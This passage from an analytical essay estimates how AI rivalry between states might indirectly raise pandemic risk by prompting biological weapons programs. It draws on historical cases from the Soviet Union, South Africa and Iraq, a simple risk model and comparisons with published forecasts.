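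The Soviet program also outlasted the rivalry. In November 1986, Soviet officials began discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close the program, without success. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the officers who had run the program advised Boris Yeltsin to continue it. A program that a state started or expanded because of an AI rivalry might also survive an agreement that ended the rivalry.

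### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa started its program, Project Coast, in 1981. Its army was fighting in Angola against forces backed by Soviet weapons and Cuban troops, the country was under a UN arms embargo, and the apartheid government faced growing resistance at home. Officials justified the project as protection against chemical attack in Angola, but its biological work mostly served covert units that wanted to kill the government's opponents. The planners also learned from Rhodesia's use of poisons against guerrillas.

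South Africa was the strongest military power in its region, so a lag in technology can't explain Project Coast. The biological work didn't replace a nuclear deterrent either, since the country was building six nuclear bombs at about the same time and used the two kinds of weapon for different purposes. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programs largely to regime change, which suggests that a government's fear of its own population can sustain a program as well as a foreign threat can.

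Iraq comes closer to the pattern in which war leads to rapid expansion. It had abandoned a 1970s effort to develop poisons for use against opponents of the regime, but took up the subject again during its war with Iran in the 1980s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition began to assemble, Saddam Hussein's government ordered a crash program. By January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. A parallel crash effort to make one nuclear bomb from reactor fuel failed. Iraq could expand its biological program that quickly only because its scientists had already been working on it for years.

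Iraq's biological weapons provide a rare test of deterrence, and they did not prevent the Gulf War. The coalition suspected that Iraq had them, vaccinated roughly 150,000 American troops against anthrax, and attacked anyway. In April 1990 Saddam had publicly threatened to use chemical weapons against Israel, but he never announced that he had biological ones. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors only later that commanders had secret advance permission to launch chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad suffered a nuclear attack. The coalition stopped short of Baghdad, but American leaders gave other reasons for this, including the limits of their UN mandate and the burden of occupying the country.

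Iraq did not use its biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, perhaps because George H. W. Bush had warned of severe retaliation. It secretly destroyed them that summer and hid the program from inspectors until 1995. Losing a war to a technologically superior enemy did not lead Saddam Hussein to rely more heavily on biological weapons, though inspections and sanctions left him little opportunity.

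### What other governments learned from the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the nearest precedent for a sudden military advantage based on computing. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, equipped mostly by the Soviet Union. After more than five weeks of bombing, the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. Fewer than one in ten of the munitions dropped from American aircraft were guided, but television showed guided bombs hitting individual buildings, and foreign officers saw how satellites, stealth aircraft and guided weapons worked together.

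Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, warned that guided conventional weapons were approaching the effect of small nuclear ones. He wanted the Soviet Union to build the same systems, but its electronics industry struggled to supply them. The Soviet biological program was already large by then, and nobody has shown that his concern led to its expansion.

China responded to the Gulf War with a long effort to modernize its conventional forces. In January 1993 its leaders told the military to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Over the following decades China invested in accurate conventional missiles, submarines, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons, while its nuclear arsenal grew slowly. The State Department has questioned whether China ever eliminated its old biological program, not whether the Gulf War revived it.

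Russia had less money after the Soviet collapse and relied on its nuclear weapons. Its military doctrine of November 1993 dropped the Soviet pledge not to use them first. After NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, a new doctrine allowed for a nuclear response to a large conventional attack. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think Russia may have kept parts of the Soviet biological program through these years, but neither connects this to American precision weapons. The closest thing to a connection is a 2012 essay in which Putin made a prediction about genetic weapons. His defense minister soon promised to carry out the tasks set in the essay, but Putin had described the new weapons as coming "in addition to nuclear weapons".

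Weaker states also looked to nuclear weapons. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, is usually credited with saying that nobody should fight the United States without them. North Korea's nuclear work began well before 1991, but after its January 2016 test, state media pointed to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi as rulers who had given up their nuclear programs and been destroyed. Several countries, including Syria and North Korea, kept their chemical weapons, while most others joined the 1993 treaty banning them. No government is known to have started a biological program because of the Gulf War.

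The Gulf War gives reason to doubt that military inferiority readily leads states to biological weapons. But it left nuclear retaliation largely intact, so governments that felt exposed could compensate by keeping, building or relying more on nuclear weapons. An AI advantage that allowed a counterforce strike would threaten that option too, and governments that feared such a strike might behave differently. The Gulf War is therefore a better guide to an AI advantage in conventional war than to one that undermines nuclear deterrence.

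### Threatened governments with no known program

Other insecure governments made similar choices. Pakistan lost its eastern half in the war of 1971, and in January 1972 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto assembled the country's scientists to build a nuclear bomb. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons effort in the early 1970s, when the United States withdrew a division of its troops, and gave it up under American pressure. Neither country is known to have sought biological weapons. The evidence on Taiwan, which was losing diplomatic recognition in the same decade, is uncertain. Cross and Carus note numerous reports that it had or may have had a biological program in the 1970s and 1980s, but no details, although much is known about its nuclear program, which was equally secret.

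Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave several governments more reason to fear for their security than most have had since 1945. Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. It responded to the invasion with drones, long-range missiles, foreign aid and requests to join NATO. In October 2024 Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership for protection, then clarified that he was asking for membership. Finland and Sweden joined the alliance. Poland bought large numbers of tanks and aircraft and discussed French nuclear protection. There is no public evidence that any of these countries sought biological weapons, and Russia's accusations have been discredited.

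Most of these states had allies or wealthy supporters, which a state isolated by AI rivalry might not. Less than five years have passed, and a small program could have escaped notice. Ukraine is still a useful case because it faced an existential threat and had a capable scientific workforce but no nuclear weapons, and its government found other things more worthwhile than biological weapons.

Russia also suffered a shock when its army failed to take Kyiv. It mobilized more soldiers, bought drones from Iran and shells from North Korea, and made nuclear threats. The United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. The construction at Sergiyev Posad makes Russia the most likely exception to the pattern, but the war is only one possible reason for that work.

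### The cases compared

| Case | Perceived threat | Behind in a key technology? | Main advocates | Other options | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928 | No specific rival; recent epidemics and gas attacks | Yes, in chemical industry | Fishman | Chemical and conventional weapons | A program lasting more than six decades |
| Japan, 1930s | Soviet Union and China | Yes, in heavy industry | Ishii | Conventional forces | Large-scale use in China |
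| Britain, 1934–1940 | Feared German biological weapons, then invasion | No clear lag | Scientists and Hankey | Bombing and chemical retaliation | A program for retaliation |
| United States, 1941–1942 | Feared German biological weapons | Only in biological weapons | Scientific advisers | Conventional and chemical weapons | A large program until 1969 |
| Britain and France after 1945 | Soviet Union | Behind both superpowers | Military chiefs, at first | Their own nuclear weapons | Both ended their programs |
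| United States, 1969 | Soviet Union | No | Meselson and others, for ending it | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Renunciation |
| Soviet Union, about 1971 | United States and China | Yes, in missiles and molecular biology | Ovchinnikov and Smirnov | More missiles; arms control | Secret expansion in violation of the BWC |
| South Africa, 1981 | Forces in Angola; opponents at home | Not within its region | Basson and the military | Conventional and nuclear weapons; negotiation | A small covert program |
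| Iraq, 1990–1991 | American-led coalition | Yes, in most military technology | Saddam's government | Leaving Kuwait; chemical weapons | Weapons filled, unused and destroyed |
| China and Russia after 1991 | American precision weapons | Yes | None known | Conventional modernization; nuclear weapons | No known new program; Russia may have kept its old one |
| Pakistan, 1972 | India | Yes | None known | Nuclear weapons | No known program |
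| Ukraine and its neighbors since 2022 | Russia | Varies | None known | Drones, allies, conventional weapons | No known program |

We can't reliably estimate from the table how often insecurity leads to programs. The cases are few and differ in many ways at once, and the entries in the advocates column depend on who later gave interviews or left papers. Zilinskas had no Soviet documents from the period to work from, while Nixon's are mostly public, so the best evidence about motives comes from a decision to end a program.

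The choice of cases matters even more. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, Carus (2017) starts with expert lists of known and suspected programs, then checks the lists' sources. This is a sensible way to find programs, but the lists would omit a frightened government that nobody suspected, whether it had no program or hid one well. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of 200 governments are badly insecure, and that six of these and three of the other 140 start programs. Someone who studied only the nine programs would find that insecure governments started two-thirds of them. Yet nine out of ten insecure governments would have started no program, even though insecurity made one almost five times as likely.

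### What the cases imply for the three views

Past cases better support the view that AI rivalry could lead states to expand existing programs than the view that it could lead them to start new ones. The Soviet Union and Iraq both enlarged existing programs when they felt inferior or expected war, and both already had scientists who could use the money. None of these cases shows a government starting a program because it lagged in a technology unrelated to biology, or because it had stopped trusting its nuclear weapons. The Soviet leaders who believed they were behind in missiles come closest, but they still had a large nuclear force and kept adding to it.

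Many threatened governments have chosen nuclear weapons, conventional weapons or allies over biological weapons. That is a reason to doubt that instability would revive biological programs, especially where those alternatives remain available. It is a weaker reason when a country has an old program and influential scientists, since the Soviet Union built the largest biological program in history even though many of its officers doubted that the weapons were useful.

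The Soviet case also reverses the order of events in the third view, because the program expanded while the BWC was new and relations were improving, not after the treaty had decayed. The treaty's weak design still made cheating easier for a government that already wanted to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from Britain's draft, and Zilinskas counts the expectation of secrecy among the reasons for the Soviet decision. South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975 and started its program six years later, with little risk of inspection.

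## How large the indirect share could be

No published estimate seems to isolate the pandemic risk that AI adds by changing what governments want. The nearest ones cover the effect of AI's technical abilities. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent if AI helped many more science graduates make a pathogen and plan its release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic. An epidemic that began in a state program would presumably count, but the survey asked only how AI's technical abilities would change the risk.

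Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, come closer to describing the indirect route. They write that the logic of deterrence could lead states toward weapons that threaten humanity's survival if politics became less stable or the BWC broke down. They don't mention AI rivalry as a cause or give a probability for either condition. Kempkey and colleagues connect AI with conflict but don't estimate the size of its effects.

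### A rough model

An estimate therefore has to start from its parts:

added risk ≈ N × T × c × r

N is the number of extra programs that AI indirectly causes states to start in the next 25 years, and T is their average length in years. c is the fraction of them that work on agents able to spread worldwide, and r is the yearly chance that such a program causes a pandemic, by use or by accident. A pandemic here is any outbreak that spreads worldwide, however many people it kills. The three cases in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

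| Case | N | T | c | r | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| High | 3 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 18% |

In the middle case, half an extra program lasting ten years adds five program-years. If a fifth of that work involves agents that can spread worldwide, that makes one additional year of such work, with a 1-in-200 chance of a pandemic. The high case adds 18 years of such work, and the low case adds 18 days.

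Strictly, the formula gives an expected number of pandemics rather than a probability. The difference is negligible in the first two cases, but 0.18 expected pandemics corresponds to about a 16 percent chance of at least one.

The high result is 3,600 times the low one. N accounts for a factor of 60, as much as the other three inputs multiplied together. The next table shows the middle case with one input changed at a time.

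| Input | High value divided by low value | Middle case with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|
| N, extra programs | 60 | 0.05% to 3% |
| r, yearly chance of a pandemic | 10 | 0.1% to 1% |
| c, fraction on agents that can spread worldwide | 4 | 0.25% to 1% |
| T, years | 1.5 | 0.5% to 0.75% |

The average of the three cases, weighted by their probabilities, can be well above the middle case. If the low case had a 50 percent chance, the middle case 45 percent and the high case 5 percent, the average would be about 1.1 percent, and the high case would account for four-fifths of it. Two people who disagree only about whether the high case deserves 5 percent or 1 percent would therefore reach quite different averages.

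The high case requires every input to be high at once. That would be very unlikely if the inputs were unrelated, but they may be linked. A rivalry intense enough to produce three programs could also lead to wars in which governments were more willing to use the weapons they had built.

### How many programs, and for how long

The count of about two dozen countries with programs since 1900 implies roughly one new program every five years, or five in 25 years. Relative to that rate, the low case adds 1 percent to the number of new programs, the middle case 10 percent and the high case more than 60 percent. But the historical rate is probably higher than the rate to expect now. Of the 11 states whose programs Millett and Snyder-Beattie date, only South Africa started its first program after the BWC entered into force.

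Forecasters have expected some growth in the number of state programs. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 80 experts, including 14 biorisk experts, and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' median forecast was that observers would think seven countries had active programs by 2050, and the biorisk experts' median was 10.5. The State Department currently lists four countries, including those it only suspects. If AI rivalry accounted for a tenth of the growth from four, N would be between 0.3 and 0.65.

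However, these forecasts reflect suspicion as well as fact. The median superforecaster predicted that 30 percent of a panel of specialists would think the United States had a biological weapons program. The forecasters were also predicting programs from all causes, so the one-tenth share assigned to AI is a guess.

Another approach is to multiply the probabilities of the five links between an AI gap and a decision to build the weapons. Suppose ten states could follow this path. If each link has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, each state has about a 3 percent chance of starting a program, and N is about 0.3. At 30 percent per link, N is about 0.02, and at 70 percent it is about 1.7. Modest disagreements about each link are therefore enough to move N from below the low case to more than halfway to the high case.

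One program can also lead to others if rivals copy it. If every program, including the copies, led to an average of 0.2 more, an initial N of 0.5 would grow to about 0.63. This copying matters much less than whether the first program happens.

Past programs seem to have lasted somewhat longer than the ten years assumed in the middle case. The dates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie collect add up to 277 program-years in 11 states, with a median of 16 years per state and a mean of 25. The Soviet Union alone accounts for 72 of those years. The typical length may be shorter, because some of their starting dates are earlier than those other historians give and small programs that left few records are missing. Even using the mean of 25 years would raise the middle case only from 0.5 to 1.25 percent.

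### Which agents the programs would work on

The value of c depends on why a government wants the weapon. A security service interested in assassination would probably choose toxins. A military program might choose a disease that does not spread between people, such as anthrax. *Anthrax revisited* finds that at least eight countries are believed or known to have included anthrax in their offensive programs, and that most military biological arsenals of the Second World War contained it.

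Some governments have worked on contagious diseases anyway. Japan used plague in China, and the Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), says that China, North Korea and Russia "historically have pursued" pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. It says they probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional agents, but this doesn't mean they are working on contagious ones today.

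A program also contributes to c only if its organism could spread worldwide despite modern medicine and public health. Plague is contagious, but doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so an ordinary strain would be unlikely to cause a pandemic now. This supports a c well below one-half for an average program. The value would be higher for a government that wanted a substitute deterrent, because it might want a weapon that could spread through a large enemy country.

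### What Sverdlovsk shows about accidents

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) recounts that staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. Most people who became ill lived or worked within four kilometers of the site. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article of as many as a thousand. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so nobody knows the true number.

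Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened thirteen years after the outbreak. By then, autopsies had confirmed that the victims inhaled the bacteria. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues later used samples from the victims to study the strain (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, 2016).

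At Sverdlovsk, a state program killed people outside its facility without anyone deciding to use a weapon. The outbreak could not have become a pandemic, because the victims did not infect others. With a contagious organism, the same filter failure might have started one, and the same cover-up would have delayed other countries' response. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the American response to COVID-19 under Joe Biden, told Axios that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program", rather than a government choosing to attack.

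One known release of this size in 277 program-years is about 0.4 percent a year. Most escapes of contagious organisms die out, so r should be lower than that. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the surrounding community. Of the seven incidents they examine closely, only the 1977 influenza spread around the world. That virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and closely resembled strains from about 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues attribute it to a laboratory accident, probably during vaccine research, and don't connect it with a weapons program. If one release in five became a pandemic, the Sverdlovsk rate would give an r of about 0.07 percent a year. Any accidents that stayed secret would raise this figure.

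Three other comparisons put r in roughly the same region:

- No biological weapons program is known to have caused a pandemic. With none in 277 program-years, a true rate above about 1.1 percent a year would be surprising, but the record can't rule out the 1 percent in the high case. If only 40 percent of those years involved contagious organisms, even 2.7 percent would be possible.
- In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected 0.15 state biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050. Spread over seven programs for 28 years, this is about 0.08 percent per program-year, or 0.4 percent if only one program in five could cause such a disaster. The biorisk experts' median was zero.
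- Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a technical assessment of American research on potentially pandemic pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. They double it to include misuse and multiply by four to cover other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent for the whole world.

The last comparison makes the middle value of r look high. At that value, one weapons program would be nearly as dangerous as all the world's civilian research of this kind, even using the upper estimate for that research. That could be true of a large, careless program that prepared its organisms for release. For a unit of thirty scientists, 0.1 percent seems more reasonable. If r is 0.1 percent and the program lasts 16 years, the middle case falls from 0.5 to 0.16 percent.

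War is the main reason for a higher estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list 18 instances of use or possible use of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. Many happened during great-power wars, and most predated the BWC. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* suggests that the risk may be especially high during such wars. An average r doesn't show this difference. For a given program, r might be 0.1 percent in an ordinary year and 5 percent in a year when its government expected to be destroyed.

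### Expanding programs and defensive laboratories

N can include expansions, but an expansion does not always count as a whole new program. If a laboratory grows by half and its risk grows in proportion, AI has added half a program. If a poison laboratory begins work on contagious organisms, AI has added nearly a whole dangerous program, even if only ten people join the staff. Risk may grow faster than staff when new employees work at an unfamiliar site, or more slowly when the added work is done in a laboratory that already has good containment.

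Expansion of existing programs could matter more than new programs because c may be much higher for expansion. Suppose an existing program already works on contagious organisms, and there is a 10 percent chance that AI rivalry causes it to double in size for ten years. The calculation is then 0.1 × 10 × 1 × 0.005, or 0.5 percent. This adds as much as the entire middle case, with an N a fifth as large. Past programs expanded under pressure more readily than governments founded new ones, so an estimate that counted only new programs would leave out a large part of the risk.

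The formula excludes defensive research because it isn't a weapons program. But if distrust over AI led governments to open secret defensive laboratories, accidents there would be just as harmful. Five extra laboratories operating for ten years, each with a 0.01 percent yearly chance of starting a pandemic, would add another 0.5 percent, as much as the middle case.

### AI could also reduce the number of programs

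N is the number of programs AI causes minus the number it prevents, so it could be negative. AI might improve monitoring enough to expose a program early or persuade a government that it would be caught. It might also steady relations between rivals by improving early warning, or make a weaker state rich enough to buy other forms of protection. Suppose AI causes 0.5 programs and prevents 0.2. With the other inputs at their middle values, AI adds 0.3 percentage points of risk. If it prevents 0.7 programs instead, it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

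Preventing a program in one country doesn't make a program in another harmless, so the average can hide an increase in risk. For example, AI could deter a cautious, well-connected government from starting a program and frighten an isolated one into starting its own. N would be zero because the two changes cancel out, but the isolated government's program might be more dangerous than the one prevented.

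AI could lower the other inputs too. Earlier discovery would shorten T, and faster detection of outbreaks could lower r by stopping a release before it spread worldwide. Axios reports that in July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a program to help prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Such defenses would reduce the danger from every source, so the indirect route's share of the total might not change.

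### Comparing the result with published totals

The best-known total comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, engineered pandemics make up about three of the roughly 17 percentage points in Ord's total for all causes. Ord means the numbers only "to show the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

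Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate from the death tolls of past wars to estimate a yearly chance of 5 in 10 million that biological warfare causes extinction. Over a century that is 0.005 percent, less than one six-hundredth of Ord's 1 in 30, though his figure also covers terrorism and accidents. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* argues that Ord gives too little support for his figure, and its author had earlier found little credible support even for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower numbers.

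In a biosecurity survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If AI helped half of non-experts make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders.

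In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 10 percent, and of one from any cause at 15 percent. The survey doesn't report how much of either figure comes from biology.

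| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case above | Pandemic of any severity from an extra state program | Life of programs started within 25 years | 0.5% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | 3.3% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Extinction from biological warfare | One year | 0.00005% |
| Williams | Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 3% (biorisk experts); 0.8% (superforecasters) |
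| Forecasting Research Institute, biosecurity survey | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | The year 2028 | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 10% if AI advances rapidly; 2% if slowly |

The indirect route's share of Ord's total depends on how many of the pandemics it causes would be existential catastrophes. Dividing the pandemic probabilities by Ord's total without that adjustment would give 15 percent in the middle case and more than 500 percent in the high case, which is impossible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in 10,000 pandemics from civilian research would threaten humanity's existence, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. At that ratio, the middle case contributes a 0.00005 percent chance of existential catastrophe, a negligible part of Ord's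 3.3 percent. A weapon designed to overcome medicine might be much worse than an escaped research strain. If one in 100 such pandemics were existential, the middle case would contribute 0.005 percent and the high case 0.18 percent, about a twentieth of Ord's total.

The biosecurity survey allows a fairer comparison, though it still requires assumptions. The middle case, spread evenly over 25 years, is 0.02 percent a year. That is about 7 percent of the median expert's baseline of 0.3 percent for all human causes, or about 1 percent of the figure for AI that matches top virologists. The low case would be well under 0.1 percent of either figure. The high case is 0.7 percent a year, more than twice the baseline. Anyone who accepts it must think that the median expert overlooked most of the danger, or that the danger will rise a great deal after 2028.

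The second possibility deserves some weight, because programs that start in the 2030s can't affect a forecast for 2028. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the 2022 tournament's forecasts into yearly rates. The experts' answers imply that the annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills over 1 percent of humanity will nearly double, rising by 0.17 percentage points, between 2023–2030 and 2030–2050. They also imply that the risk will decline after 2050, so a yearly average for the whole century would hide both changes.

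Outbreaks can differ as much in death toll as in probability. In the model of lone attackers, an increase of 0.85 percentage points in the annual probability of an epidemic adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If a pandemic from a state program killed the same number, the middle case would mean about 280 expected deaths a year and the high case about 10,000. A government's scientists might produce a deadlier pathogen than a lone attacker could, so state programs could account for a large share of the deaths even if they caused few of the outbreaks.

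### Why the share has no single value

When AI rivalry causes a program and AI tools also help its scientists, even perfect estimates would not settle how much of the risk to attribute to the indirect route. If the tools doubled the program's yearly chance of causing a pandemic, the added risk in the middle case would rise from 0.5 to 1 percent. That increase would require both the rivalry and the tools.

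The indirect route's share is hard to define because its effect depends on whether the direct route is also present. Suppose the risk is 1 unit with neither route, 2 with only the indirect route, 3 with only the direct route and 6 with both. Together the two routes add 5 units. Adding the indirect route to a world with neither raises the risk by 1 unit, but removing it from a world with both lowers the risk by 3.

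The Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result, averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could come. The indirect route adds 1 unit if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is 2. The direct route adds 2 units if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3.

| Method | Indirect route | Direct route | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
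| Add each route alone | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Remove each route from a world with both | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shapley average | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Only the Shapley average adds up to the 5 units that AI contributes. Adding each route on its own leaves 2 units unexplained, and removing each on its own counts those 2 units twice. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own models, where treating pathways as independent can understate the total if they reinforce one another, and can count a common cause more than once.

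The right method depends on the decision. A diplomat who wants to know how much easing the rivalry would reduce the risk once capable AI tools exist should use the saving of 3 units, half of the total risk of 6. A government dividing a fixed budget between diplomacy and safeguards on AI models might prefer the Shapley average, though it would also need to know what each measure costs and how well it works. The increase of 1 unit mainly helps to assess whether rivalry would be dangerous if the safeguards blocked technical help completely.

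Experts also disagree in practice about how much risk to attribute to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about 67 percent of global catastrophic risk to AI if it advanced rapidly, and about 30 percent if it advanced slowly. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought other causes were substantial by themselves. A pandemic from a program started out of fear of a rival's AI would fall between these positions, especially if the program's scientists had never used AI.

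The indirect share also depends on timing. AI rivalry might lead a government to start a program in 2032 instead of 2035. If the program would have closed in the same year either way, AI would have caused three additional program-years, not the whole program. Historians would have trouble distinguishing this case from one in which the program would never have existed without AI rivalry, because the minutes and budget requests could be the same in both.
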